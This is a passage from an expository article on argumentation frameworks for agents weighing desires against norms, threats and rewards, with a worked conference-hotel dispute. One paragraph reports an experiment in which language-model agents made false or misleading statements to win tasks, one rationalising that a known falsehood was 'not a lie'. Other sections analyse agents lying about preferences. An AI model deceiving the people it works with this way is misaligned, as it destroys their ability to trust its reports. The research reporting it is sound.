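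The objection that an action is expensive attacks the argument for acting. Without further arguments, the objection stands and the agent does not act. If the agent then argues that the action is worth more than the money, this preference argument cancels the attack, and all three arguments form a single preferred extension. The agent acts and still accepts that acting is expensive. If the argument for acting also attacked the objection, no conflict-free set could contain both.

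Punishment depends on this feature because an agent that decides to break a norm must be able to both keep its desire and accept the penalty.

### What carries over from Dung

According to Modgil and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, the fundamental lemma still holds in the extended theory, every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, and every extended framework has at least one preferred extension. Agents can therefore build up a position step by step, and a debate always has an outcome, even if no argument ends up justified.

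Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon (2010), in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, compare five properties of Dung's frameworks and find that only the fundamental lemma holds for every extended framework. Modgil gives an example of what can go wrong, which *AFRA* (2018) repeats: *B* attacks *A*, *C* attacks *B*, and *B* also attacks *C*'s attack on *B*. *B* is then itself the argument for preferring *B* to *C*.

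No argument attacks *C*, so the grounded extension starts with *C*. It then adds *A*, because *C* defeats *B* as long as one has not accepted *B*. But accepting *B* cancels *C*'s attack, so one can also hold {*C*, *B*}. The preferred extensions are therefore {*C*, *A*} and {*C*, *B*}. *A* is missing from the second, so it is not justified, even though it belongs to the grounded extension, which is supposed to be cautious. This cannot happen in Dung's frameworks, where every preferred extension contains the grounded one. *A* is also acceptable with respect to {*C*} but not with respect to the larger set {*C*, *B*}, whereas in Dung's frameworks enlarging a set never removes a defence.

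Removing *A* from the example shows that another of Dung's results does not carry over. In Dung's frameworks, every stable extension (a conflict-free set that defeats everything outside it) is preferred. Here {*C*} is stable because *C* defeats *B* relative to it, but it is not preferred because {*C*, *B*} is admissible and larger. Modgil originally stated that this result carried over, and Dunne and colleagues credit Dung with pointing out the error.

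Hierarchical frameworks avoid the problem with the grounded extension by dividing arguments into levels. Ordinary attacks occur only within a level, and attacks on attacks come only from the level above, so no argument can attack an attack on itself. The weather dispute has three such levels, with the forecasts at the bottom, the comparisons of the BBC and CNN above them, and Rigour at the top. In *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil and Prakken (2010) include the dispute between norms and desires among the applications for which hierarchical frameworks are enough.

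Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn a hierarchical framework into an ordinary Dung framework. They replace each attack of *A* on *B* with a chain: *A* attacks "*A* is not acceptable", which attacks "*A* defeats *B*", which attacks *B*. A preference argument against the original attack then attacks "*A* defeats *B*". The original arguments keep their status, so existing programs for Dung's frameworks can evaluate the result. In *Metalevel Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon take up the general idea of a Dung framework whose arguments are statements about other arguments.

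The translation needs those additional arguments. Dvořák and colleagues prove that some extended frameworks have sets of extensions that no Dung framework with the same arguments can reproduce. One of their examples has the stable extensions {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *e*}. In a Dung framework, neither *a* nor *b* could attack *e*, because each appears with *e* in one of the extensions. {*a*, *b*} would therefore leave *e* unattacked and would not be stable.

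### The cost of computing an answer

Dunne and colleagues found that the main questions are as hard for extended frameworks as for Dung's. A computer can check whether an argument is acceptable with respect to a given set, check whether a given set is admissible, and construct the grounded extension, all in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments.

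Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one admissible set is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed set quickly, but no polynomial-time method of finding one exists unless P = NP. Deciding whether an argument is justified, as Modgil and Luck's approach requires, is harder still in theory. That problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains all of NP. The difficulty comes from having to consider every preferred extension. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments, for example, have 2²⁰ preferred extensions, or more than a million.

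These worst-case results matter little for a dispute over one hotel, with perhaps a dozen arguments, but matter more for a system that has to settle many connected disputes at once.

Opening preferences to argument does make one problem harder, that of deciding whether a set of conflicting arguments can be made conflict-free by adding more arguments. This is never possible in a Dung framework, because adding arguments never removes an attack. In an extended framework, added preference arguments might cancel the attacks, and Dunne and colleagues prove that deciding whether they can is NP-complete. The corresponding problem for value-based frameworks takes only polynomial time.

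Dvořák and colleagues made acceptability easier to test by showing that one reinstatement set is enough for a whole set *S*. A program lists all the defeats by members of *S*, then deletes any defeat whose underlying attack is attacked by an argument that no remaining defeat targets. It repeats this until no more defeats can be deleted. An argument is acceptable if the remaining defeats include one against each argument that defeats it relative to *S*. For {Hot}, the list contains only Hot's defeat of Cool. Trust attacks the underlying attack, and the list contains no defeat of Trust, so the program deletes the defeat and Hot has no defence.

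They used this test in GERD, an online tool that translates an extended framework into a logic program and uses an existing solver to find the extensions. Their paper does not give the tool's speed and leaves performance tests to later work. In *Labellings and Games for Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2009), Modgil developed argument games for debates between agents. These games cover some kinds of extension, and in them two sides take turns attacking and defending a claim.

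### Preferences in ASPIC+

Dung's framework does not explain where arguments come from or why one attacks another. ASPIC+ builds arguments from premises and rules of inference, which are either strict, with no exceptions, or defeasible, with conclusions that presumably hold. For example, the argument Hot could start from the premise that CNN forecasts heat and apply the defeasible rule that what CNN forecasts will presumably happen. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken trace ASPIC+ back to the work of John Pollock.

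An opponent can attack such an argument in three places. Undermining attacks a premise, for instance by showing that CNN made no such forecast. Rebutting attacks a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule, as the BBC's forecast does. Undercutting attacks the step from premise to conclusion, perhaps because CNN's weather model was faulty that day. A preference can stop an undermining or rebutting attack if the attacker is weaker than the part it attacks, but it cannot stop an undercutting attack. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) contrasts this approach with preference-based and value-based frameworks, which do not represent the internal structure of arguments.

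The basic version of ASPIC+ takes the ranking of arguments as given. In their 2010 paper, Modgil and Prakken made the ranking open to argument by combining ASPIC+ with hierarchical extended frameworks. They also let several arguments jointly attack an attack. Suppose one argument uses rules *r*₁ and *r*₂, and its rival uses *r*₃. An argument that *r*₁ is better than *r*₃ and another that *r*₂ is better than *r*₃ may together show that the first argument is stronger, although neither does so alone. Modgil and Prakken proved that, under stated assumptions about the rules and the ranking, the conclusions of any resulting extension are consistent.

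When preferences cancel attacks, two conflicting arguments may both be accepted, so consistency can be lost. Defeat had been used to determine both which sets of arguments are conflict-free and which arguments are acceptable. Modgil and Prakken (2011), in *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, instead use attacks alone to determine conflict-freeness and let preferences affect only acceptability. An argument and its attacker can then never belong to the same extension, however strong the preference between them.

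That rule works for beliefs about the weather but would block Modgil and Luck's treatment of punishment. The agent can both stay on the beach and lose the Leipzig funding, and the enforcer's argument attacks the desire only to put pressure on the agent. To model the hotel dispute in this version of ASPIC+, a designer would have to represent pressure separately from contradiction.

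## How punishments and rewards enter the argument

In Modgil and Luck's framework, an agent and the system's agents resolve a conflict through a persuasion dialogue. One party makes a claim, usually a desire such as staying on Waikiki beach, and the others try to persuade that party to give it up. Participants may make assertions, challenge premises or concede points. When the dialogue ends, their arguments form an extended argumentation framework, and the justified arguments determine what everyone does next. The parties argue about the beliefs behind each goal before they argue about the goals.

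### Beliefs before goals

A belief argument uses only an agent's belief base, as in "CNN forecasts heat, so it will be hot in Hawaii". A goal argument also uses goal rules or intentions, as in "it will be hot in Hawaii and I am going to a conference there, so I should stay on the beach".

A goal argument can attack another only if both are "agreed". If bel(*A*) is the set of beliefs that argument *A* relies on, then *A* is agreed when every belief α in bel(*A*) meets this condition:

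if the agents have finished a dialogue about α, then α is the conclusion of a justified argument in that dialogue

The condition applies to all parties. A traveller that loses the debate about the weather does not put forward its desire. An agent need not adopt a normative goal if it has shown that the goal rests on a false belief. The enforcer must drop its threat if the agent proves that the Leipzig meeting belongs to a European Union project, though it may then look for another punishment.

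A belief that nobody has debated is accepted automatically. This keeps dialogues short, but an enforcer's mistake goes uncorrected unless someone notices it and has the evidence to contest it.

Modgil and Luck have the parties argue about beliefs first to prevent wishful thinking. Broersen and colleagues ranked beliefs above desires in BOID for the same reason. If the parties argued about everything at once, the agent's desire for a beach holiday could influence whether they conclude that Hawaii will be hot. Under the two-stage procedure, they settle that question before considering anyone's desires.

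During the argument over goals, only belief arguments may cancel an attack. A statement such as "the beach matters more to me than Leipzig" therefore counts as a belief about the merits of two goals.

### Conflicts, hinders and benefits

Three relations determine which goal arguments attack each other. The first, conflicts(*B*, *A*), means that nobody can adopt both the goal of *B* and the goal of *A*. The second, hinders(*B*, *i*), means that the goal of *B* hinders the intention *i*, and the third, benefits(*B*, *i*), means that the goal of *B* benefits *i*.

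Let *A* be a goal argument of an agent whose intention base is *I*, and let *B* be a goal argument of a different agent. Their Definition 11 then gives two rules:

*A* and *B* attack each other if conflicts(*B*, *A*), or if benefits(*B*, *i*) for some *i* in *I*

*B* attacks *A* if hinders(*B*, *i*) for some *i* in *I*

The general framework leaves open how agents work out whether a punishment hinders an intention or a reward benefits one. In Modgil and Luck's logic-program version, a punishment hinders an intention if the two lead to contradictory conclusions. A reward benefits an intention only if the enforcer's strict rules lead from the reward to exactly what the agent intends. For example, a free laptop would benefit an intention to have a laptop, but a voucher for half the price would not.

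In the table, Beach is the argument for the desire, Cheap is the argument for the normative goal, Deny is the argument for withholding the Leipzig money, and Laptop is the argument for the reward.

| Arguments | Direction of attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and Cheap | both ways | the agent can adopt only one of the two goals |
| Beach and Laptop | both ways | the agent must give up the beach to receive the laptop |
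| Beach and Deny | from Deny to Beach | the agent can stay on the beach and lose the money |

### Why a punishment attacks in one direction

The attacks by sanctions represent the conditions the enforcers set. The agent gets the reward only if it complies, so it cannot have both the laptop and the beach. It is punished only if it violates the norm, so it loses funding only if it goes to the beach.

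If the agent argues that it values the beach more than the Leipzig meeting, this preference argument cancels Deny's attack on Beach. Since Beach does not attack Deny, one extension can then contain both, meaning the agent breaks the norm and accepts the punishment. The agent also needs to argue that its desire outweighs the norm, because Beach and Cheap would otherwise still attack each other.

Other attack directions would give absurd results. If Beach also attacked Deny, the same preference argument would leave that attack in force. Beach would then defeat Deny, and the agent would get the beach and keep its funding. If Laptop attacked Beach but Beach did not attack Laptop, an agent that preferred the beach could cancel the attack and receive a reward for breaking the norm.

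The directions of the attacks also give threats an advantage over offers. Suppose Beach and Cheap are deadlocked and nobody has stated a preference. If an enforcer adds Deny, Deny defeats Beach and nothing attacks Deny, so Cheap is justified. If the enforcer adds Laptop instead, the preferred extensions are {Beach} and {Cheap, Laptop}, and the deadlock continues. An enforcer that offers a reward therefore has to argue that the reward is worth more than the desire, while even a trivial punishment works until the agent argues that it matters less than the desire.

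### From arguments to intentions

If the argument for the desire is justified, the agent adds the desire to its intentions, and the enforcers add to theirs any punishment goals whose arguments are justified. If the argument for the desire is not justified but an argument for the normative goal is, the agent adds the normative goal to its intentions, and the enforcers add to theirs any reward goals whose arguments are justified.

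An enforcer cannot act on a justified punishment argument alone. Deny remains justified even when the agent gives in to the threat, because no argument attacks it. The enforcer must also check that the desire won. Otherwise, it would withhold the money from an agent that had just agreed to comply.

The rule handles a draw less well. If neither Beach nor Cheap is justified, nobody adds anything, and the agent leaves for Hawaii with no intention about where to sleep.

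Repeated threats cause another problem when the agent weighs each punishment separately. Suppose an enforcer threatens to withhold the Leipzig money and, when that fails, to take away the agent's office. The agent may value the beach above either the money or the office, and so defeat each threat. Both punishment arguments are then justified, and the agent suffers both punishments, even if together they matter more to it than the beach. To avoid this, the parties would need to compare the desire with all the punishments at once.

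### When the agent argues for the norm

An agent with the hotel norm in its own goal base could itself put forward Cheap, perhaps to consider both options openly. Definition 11 then gives the wrong attacks.

Under the definition, a sanction that affects one of an agent's intentions attacks every goal argument of that agent. Withholding the Leipzig money hinders one of the agent's intentions, so Deny attacks the agent's argument for the cheap hotel as well as its argument for the beach. The threat meant to make the agent comply would then count against compliance. The same problem arises with the laptop reward, since Laptop and Cheap would attack each other and the agent could not both comply and collect its reward.

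The definition also requires the attacking arguments to come from different agents. If Beach and Cheap both belong to the traveller, they do not attack each other, although nobody can follow both. Without preference arguments, Deny defeats both and the traveller adopts neither. Modgil and Luck say in a footnote that they do not directly address conflicts among an agent's own desires, but here one of the goals comes from a norm. The logic-program version does not repeat the requirement that the agents differ, so Beach and Cheap attack each other there, but the sanctions still attack Cheap.

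In the worked example, a separate system agent puts forward the normative goal, which avoids the problem. A more general fix would let a sanction attack only the goal arguments that conflict with the norm it enforces. López y López and colleagues' model already links each sanction to its norm, because it lists punishments and rewards as parts of the norm. This change would also protect unrelated goals. Under the current definition, if the agent argued for hiring a car in the same dialogue, the threat to its Leipzig funding would attack that argument too.

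### Lying about preferences

An agent that pretends not to fear a punishment is hard to catch. An enforcer can check whether the Leipzig meeting belongs to a European project but has no similar way to check how much the agent wants to go.

A punishment that the enforcer really carries out gives some protection. Suppose the Leipzig meeting is worth 8 to the agent, a laptop 6, the beach 5 and the cheap hotel nothing. An honest agent gives in to the threat and keeps Leipzig, for a total of 8. If it falsely claims to prefer the beach and the enforcers stop there, it gets the beach and loses Leipzig, for a total of 5. But if they respond by offering a laptop, it takes the cheap hotel and gets both Leipzig and the laptop, for a total of 14. If *p* is the probability of the offer, lying pays on average when

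14*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 8

that is, when *p* is greater than one third. The enforcers could remove the temptation by never offering a reward after a threat has failed, but they would then have no reward to offer agents that truly prefer the beach.

Researchers have studied the general problem using mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce a good outcome. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to Dung's frameworks. In their mechanism, all agents reveal their arguments simultaneously, and a judge accepts those in the grounded extension. The mechanism is strategy-proof if each agent does best by revealing its arguments truthfully, whatever the others do. Rahwan and Larson considered agents that want as many of their arguments accepted as possible and can hide arguments but not invent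 them. They proved that, for these agents, the mechanism is strategy-proof only under certain conditions on which arguments defeat which.

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, considered agents that each care about a single "focal" argument. In their example, an agent gains by withholding an undefeated argument. α₁ defeats α₂, α₂ defeats α₃, and α₃ defeats α₄. One agent holds α₁ and α₄ and wants α₄ accepted, while two others hold α₂ and α₃. If all the agents reveal their arguments, α₁ defeats α₂, so α₃ is accepted and α₄ is rejected. If the first agent withholds α₁, α₂ defeats α₃ and α₄ is accepted.

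An agent provably never gains by hiding arguments if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument. If agents can also invent arguments, honesty is still the best strategy if a second condition also holds, that no argument an agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. The hotel dispute fails this second condition because an agent that really prefers Leipzig could invent the argument "I prefer the beach", which defends Beach by cancelling Deny's attack.

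That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that an agent can gain by lying. Rahwan and colleagues also give an exact test, which requires that an agent can never turn a losing focal argument into a winning one by changing what it reveals. The hotel dispute can fail this test too, since one false statement about preferences may make Beach win. Rahwan and colleagues' agents care only about winning, but the traveller also cares about the money for Leipzig, so a punishment can still deter it from lying. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, examines the question for preferred extensions, which Modgil and Luck use.

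To rule out invented arguments, Rahwan and colleagues assume a verifier who can tell whether an agent was in a position to make the argument. They compare lying to perjury in court. The assumption suits evidence about meetings better than statements about wishes.

An agent can also exploit private information. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a game in which two players take turns adding arguments from their own stocks, and each benefits from keeping its stock private. Modgil and Luck remove part of this advantage by letting enforcers use everyone's intentions, but preferences remain private. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) proves that choosing which private rules to play at a given move is NP-complete, even when checking what follows from the rules takes only polynomial time. Manipulation can therefore be hard to compute, but this difficulty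 offers little protection in a dispute with only a dozen arguments.

An agent may also be able to manipulate the outcome by influencing which considerations count. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) models an agent that chooses which perspectives are relevant to a dispute, and hence which attacks succeed. In the paper's example, the agent's argument loses under every order of priority when all the perspectives are relevant, but wins when the agent makes only some of them relevant. Modgil and Luck's participants have some defence against this, because anyone in the dialogue can bring up a consideration left out by another.

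Language-model agents do misstate their reasons. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents could claim a task for their users only by saying something false or misleading, revealing a confidential reason or refusing to explain. Adding an honesty instruction had no clear effect. Of 100 agents that received it, 28 made false statements and 38 made misleading ones, compared with 30 and 34 without it. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a statement was false, then concluded "it's not a lie". Settling beliefs first would not necessarily prevent this, because the agent had already recognised that the statement was false.

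### Threats and rewards in negotiation

Modgil and Luck criticise existing work for leaving out other agents' punishments and rewards. This is true of the work on conflicts between goals that they discuss, but research on negotiation had dealt with threats and promises ten years earlier. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, describe robots collecting minerals on Mars. One robot asks a second to scan a dimly lit area with its camera, and the second refuses because it would lose digging time. The first can threaten to smash the camera lens, or offer to help sort the second's samples. As in the hotel dispute, the sanction concerns a different goal from the one they disagree about.

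A robot in this model threatens another only after the other refuses. It looks for an action it can take that would damage a goal the other robot values more than the goal behind the refusal. It may start with a weak threat and escalate.

Kraus and colleagues do not assume that agents are honest, so the robot that receives a threat has to judge whether the other robot would carry it out. Smashing a lens may have drawbacks for the attacker, and once the refusal is final, its only reason to go ahead may be to protect its reputation. That reason disappears if its opponent has no memory of past encounters. The exception is a "bounded" threat, for which the threatening agent has made arrangements in advance.

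Modgil and Luck avoid the question of credibility, because an enforcer automatically adds a justified punishment to its intentions when the agent breaks the norm. In an open system, agents would still need a reason to believe that the enforcer follows this rule.

Amgoud and Prade, in *Generation and evaluation of different types of arguments in negotiation*, define threats and rewards in logic. Let *H* be a set of the speaker's beliefs, *h* what the speaker wants, and φ a goal that it attributes to the listener. With ⊢ meaning "implies", the central conditions are

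threat: *H* ∪ {¬*h*} ⊢ ¬φ

reward: *H* ∪ {*h*} ⊢ φ

A speaker making a threat claims that the listener will lose φ unless *h* happens, and a speaker offering a reward claims that *h* will bring about φ. The force of either is the certainty of the least certain belief in *H* or the importance of φ, whichever is smaller. In one example, a boss is certain (1) that unfinished work will mean overtime and believes that avoiding overtime has an importance of 0.7 to the worker, so the threat has a force of min(1, 0.7) = 0.7.

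The speaker calculates a threat's force from its estimate of the listener's goals, while the listener uses its actual goals, so they may disagree about how strong the threat is. Amgoud and Prade's agents can dispute the beliefs behind a threat, much as the traveller can dispute what the enforcer believes about Leipzig. But the formula fixes how force depends on certainty and importance, whereas Modgil and Luck let the participants argue about any ground for preferring one goal to another. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) points out that threats against equally important goals can have equal force, and adds the speaker's credibility and the status of the listener's goal to the calculation.

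Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003), in *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, used threats, rewards and appeals. Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007), in *Negotiating using rewards*, kept only the rewards. They argued that threats tend to break down relationships and are hard to assess because there is no guarantee that the threatening agent will carry them out. Their protocol records a promised reward as a commitment that an institution can check. For example, a car dealer might persuade a buyer to take a blue car instead of a red one by promising at least 10 per cent off the next service.

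They tested a tactic based on such promises in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds of bargaining, the second held only if the first ended in agreement. Compared with standard tactics without rewards, it produced deals worth up to 26 per cent more to the agents and needed 21 times fewer messages. This is good evidence that promises can speed up bargaining between two parties that expect to meet again. However, the test included no norms or enforcers, so it does not show how well rewards secure compliance.

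### What the 2008 paper left undone

Modgil and Luck said that dialogue protocols, algorithms and argument games were needed before anyone could evaluate a prototype. Modgil's argument games, the complexity results of Dunne and colleagues and the GERD tool met part of this need, but the dialogues took longer. In *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, Modgil observed that existing dialogue models still did not accommodate arguments about conflicting preferences. He supplied a dialogue framework in which the agents' statements build up an ASPIC+ theory, whose arguments form an extended framework. The dialogue framework covers persuasion in general and was not designed specifically for enforcers and sanctions.

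The 2008 framework also does not cover whether the agent can carry out its goals. An agent might win the argument for the beach, accept the loss of its Leipzig funding, and then find every beach hotel full. Modgil and Luck acknowledge that feasibility should play a part and note that earlier work on conflicting desires included it. Later research on planning under norms covers feasibility, but the agent there has no enforcer to argue with.

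No one seems to have since tested the complete method, from the debate over beliefs to the enforcers' intentions, in an experiment. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) reviews related work and finds several frameworks for normative and legal argument, but no comprehensive formal model of how agents reason from arguments about norms.

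## A worked dispute over a conference hotel

Modgil and Luck work through the Hawaii case with four agents: the traveller, a system agent that informs others of their obligations, one enforcer that can deny funding and another that can provide a laptop. Each agent's rules are written in a simplified version of a logic-programming language that Prakken and Sartor published in 1997. The dispute takes six moves, and every move after the first reverses the outcome.

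### Strict rules, defeasible rules and rankings

A rule has a conclusion and usually some conditions. As in ASPIC+, it is either strict or defeasible. Strict rules are written with →, and nobody in the dialogue may dispute them. Defeasible rules are written with ⇒, and a stronger argument can override their conclusions. A rule without conditions states something, such as a fact or an intention. The table lists the main rules in words.

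| Rule | Owner | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach rule | traveller | defeasible | if Hawaii is hot and the traveller is going to a conference there, it should stay on Waikiki beach |
| Hotel rule | system agent | defeasible | anyone going to a conference should stay in a cheap hotel there |
| Location rule | system agent | strict | anyone staying in a cheap hotel in Hawaii is not staying on Waikiki |
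| Funding rule | funding enforcer | defeasible | if an agent intends to attend a meeting that is not part of a European Union project, deny it the funding |
| Refusal rule | funding enforcer | strict | if the enforcer denies an agent the funding for a meeting, the agent does not have that funding |
| Laptop rule | laptop enforcer | defeasible | if an agent intends to have a laptop, provide one |
| Delivery rule | laptop enforcer | strict | if the enforcer provides an agent with a laptop, the agent has a laptop |

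Agents build an argument by chaining rules. Every condition of a rule must be the conclusion of an earlier rule in the chain, and the conclusion of the last rule is the argument's claim. The traveller's argument for the beach has three links:

1. ⇒ Hawaii is hot (a belief)
2. ⇒ the traveller attends a conference in Hawaii (an intention)
3. Hawaii is hot ∧ the traveller attends a conference in Hawaii ⇒ the traveller stays on Waikiki (the beach rule)

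The argument for denying the funding also has three links, but it starts from another agent's intention. The traveller intends to attend the Leipzig meeting, which is not part of a European Union project, so under the funding rule the enforcer should deny the money.

Strict rules can reveal conflicts between claims that don't contradict each other directly. The location rule implies that anyone staying in a cheap hotel in Hawaii is not staying on Waikiki, which contradicts the traveller's claim, although "cheap hotel" and "Waikiki" are compatible without the rule. Similarly, the refusal rule implies that if the enforcer's goal is met, the traveller has no funding. This contradicts the traveller's intention to have the money for Leipzig, so the punishment hinders that intention. Because strict rules cannot be disputed, the traveller cannot reply that a cheap hostel has just opened on Waikiki,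 although that would give both sides what they want.

Modgil and Luck's rules do not work backwards, so the location rule does not allow anyone to conclude that a guest on Waikiki is not in a cheap hotel. The two arguments still attack each other, because Modgil and Luck's definition of attack requires only that strict rules lead the arguments to contradictory conclusions. But in the later ASPIC+ framework, an argument cannot attack a conclusion that another argument reached by a strict rule, so the argument for the beach could not attack the argument for the cheap hotel. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken recommend adding the reversed form of every strict rule, because if a rule guarantees its conclusion and the conclusion is false, its conditions cannot all be true.

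Every rule has a name, and rules can mention other rules by name. The expression *x* ≺ *y* means that rule *y* has priority over rule *x*, so an agent can use one rule to conclude that

hotel rule ≺ beach rule

Four strict rules keep such rankings coherent. For example, if *x* ≺ *y*, then *y* ≺ *x* is false, so two arguments that rank the same two rules in opposite orders attack each other.

The agents compare two goal arguments only by the defeasible rules that produced the two claims, ignoring the earlier links in each argument. Modgil and Prakken call this the last-link principle in their 2010 paper. Once the others have accepted that Hawaii will be hot, a traveller with a doubtful forecast has as strong a case for the beach as one with an excellent forecast.

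### The six moves

There is exactly one preferred extension after each move. Modgil and Luck state it for the third, fifth and sixth moves, and it follows from their definitions for the others. As before, Beach is the argument for the desire, Cheap for the normative goal, Deny for the punishment and Laptop for the reward.

The traveller opens with Beach, having already persuaded a system agent that Hawaii will be hot. Nothing attacks the argument, so the preferred extension is

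{Beach}

and the traveller would book a room on Waikiki if nobody objected.

The system agent replies with Cheap. Beach and Cheap attack each other, so the system agent adds an argument about their strength. The hotel rule expresses a norm, the beach rule expresses a desire, and norms have priority over desires. Call this argument Social. It cancels Beach's attack on Cheap, while Cheap's attack on Beach still succeeds. The preferred extension is now

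{Cheap, Social}

and the traveller should comply.

The third move contains two arguments. In the first, Selfish, the traveller accepts that one rule expresses a norm and the other a desire, but concludes that desires have priority over norms. Selfish cancels Cheap's attack on Beach. It also contradicts Social, so the two attack each other. If the traveller stopped there, neither hotel would be justified.

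The traveller therefore adds Budget, an argument about which ranking to use. The project has plenty of money left, a high budget makes this an exceptional case, and in exceptional cases the selfish ranking has priority over the social one. Budget cancels Social's attack on Selfish. Selfish then defeats Social, which leaves nothing to cancel Beach's attack on Cheap. The result is

{Beach, Selfish, Budget}

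and the traveller may break the norm.

Broersen and colleagues also used "selfish" and "social" to name types of BOID agent. Modgil and Luck turn the two types into rules that agents can argue about, so the same traveller can be selfish when the budget is high and social when it is low.

The funding enforcer makes the fourth move by putting forward Deny, after the participants have agreed that the Leipzig meeting is not part of a European Union project. Deny attacks Beach, Beach does not attack it in return, and nobody has yet compared the two. Beach is therefore defeated, and since Beach was the only argument that defeated Cheap, the preferred extension becomes

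{Cheap, Deny, Selfish, Budget}

The traveller now books the cheap hotel under threat, and its only motive is the Leipzig money. Selfish is still in the extension, so the participants accept that the traveller's desire outranks the norm, even though the traveller doesn't act on that desire.

In the fifth move, the traveller answers that the beach is worth more to it than the trip. Formally, this argument, called Outweigh here, has the claim

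funding rule ≺ beach rule

It cancels Deny's attack on Beach. Beach then defeats Cheap again, and because Beach and Deny no longer exclude each other, the extension contains both:

{Beach, Deny, Selfish, Budget, Outweigh}

The traveller breaks the norm and loses its funding.

The laptop enforcer makes the last move. Its argument Laptop rests on the traveller's intention to have a laptop, and Laptop and Beach attack each other. The enforcer adds Suffice, which ranks the beach rule below the laptop rule and so cancels Beach's attack on Laptop. The traveller accepts this, and the dialogue ends with

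{Cheap, Deny, Laptop, Selfish, Budget, Outweigh, Suffice}

The traveller now intends to book a cheap room, and the enforcer intends to provide a laptop. The hotel rule is still below the beach rule in the ranking everyone has accepted, and Cheap wins only because Laptop has defeated Cheap's rival.

### Preferences without reasons

Outweigh and Suffice determine whether the sanctions work, but neither contains much of a reason. Outweigh is a single rule without conditions, so the traveller just asserts that it prefers the beach. Modgil and Luck remark that the traveller may have another source of funding in mind, but they leave this out of the argument. The explanation would also fit badly with the refusal rule, which says that a traveller has no funding at all if the enforcer turns it down.

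The argument Suffice has two links. The laptop rule offers a reward and the beach rule expresses a desire, and rewards have priority over desires, so this reward has priority. The argument does not depend on the reward being a laptop. If the enforcer had offered a pencil to a traveller that intended to have one, the same general rule would have ranked the pencil above the beach. The argument succeeds because the traveller does not contest it.

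Budget is different because it rests on a fact about the situation that another agent could check and dispute. The agents in the example thus give reasons for ranking a desire above a norm, but not for ranking a desire above or below a sanction. The framework also allows reasons of the second kind. For instance, the traveller could have argued that the Leipzig meeting will be available online, and the enforcer could have replied that only those present may vote.

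### Changing the case

Suppose the laptop enforcer makes its offer but leaves out Suffice. Laptop and Beach then defeat each other, and there are two preferred extensions:

{Beach, Deny, Selfish, Budget, Outweigh}

{Cheap, Deny, Laptop, Selfish, Budget, Outweigh}

Neither hotel is justified, so the traveller adopts neither goal and avoids punishment. Before the offer, the traveller was about to break the norm and be punished. If the enforcer offers a reward without arguing for its value, the traveller gets no hotel and no laptop but keeps its Leipzig funding. The hotels are also deadlocked if the enforcer puts forward Suffice and the traveller flatly contradicts it, unless somebody gives a reason for preferring one ranking to the other.

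If the traveller can show that the Leipzig meeting is part of a European Union project, the enforcer cannot make the threat. The result of the third move stands, and the traveller stays on the beach and keeps its funding. The laptop enforcer can still intervene, which gives

{Cheap, Laptop, Selfish, Budget, Suffice}

This is the original final extension with Deny and Outweigh removed. The threat therefore did not affect the final choice of hotel in the original dispute. If the laptop enforcer had spoken right after the third move, the traveller would have agreed to the cheap hotel two moves earlier.

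The budget matters more. If little money is left and the traveller cannot use Budget, the third move ends in a draw between {Beach, Selfish} and {Cheap, Social}. The threat still secures compliance. When the traveller answers with Outweigh, however, the draw returns:

{Beach, Deny, Selfish, Outweigh}

{Cheap, Deny, Social, Outweigh}

With a high budget, the traveller could break the norm by showing that it was willing to lose the Leipzig money. That willingness is not enough when the budget is low, and the laptop, together with Suffice, still leads the traveller to comply.

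### The punishment that remains justified

Deny belongs to the final extension because no argument ever attacks it, but Modgil and Luck mention only Cheap and Laptop when describing that extension. Elsewhere, they summarise their method by saying that agents adopt the claims of justified arguments as intentions. An enforcer that followed this summary would punish the compliant traveller, and only the paper's more detailed rule for updating intentions prevents this.

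The difficulty begins with the funding rule, which doesn't mention hotels or violations. Read literally, it gives the enforcer a reason to deny funding for every meeting outside a European Union project, whichever hotel the participants use. The laptop rule is just as broad, since it gives the enforcer a reason to provide a laptop to anyone who intends to have one. But Laptop and Beach attack each other, which keeps the laptop from an agent that wins the argument for the beach, whereas no attack connects Deny with Cheap.

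Adding the condition that the traveller intends to stay on the beach would not repair the funding rule, because the traveller forms that intention only when the dialogue ends, too late for the enforcer to construct the threat. If the condition were that the traveller has argued for the beach, the enforcer could make the threat in time, but the condition would remain true after the traveller had given in.

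Another possible repair is to let Cheap attack Deny, on the ground that an agent that complies deserves no punishment. This would make the threat useless. At the fourth move, Deny would defeat Beach, Beach would defeat Cheap, and Cheap would defeat Deny. None of the three could then belong to an admissible set, and the preferred extension would shrink to

{Selfish, Budget}

The circle arises from how threats work. If the traveller complies, the threat lapses, but without the threat the traveller has no motive to comply. The threat has to remain in force during the argument, even though the enforcer will not carry it out if the traveller complies. A programmer who used an existing solver to find the justified arguments would therefore have to add a separate check for compliance.

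## How strong a punishment or reward must be and who applies it

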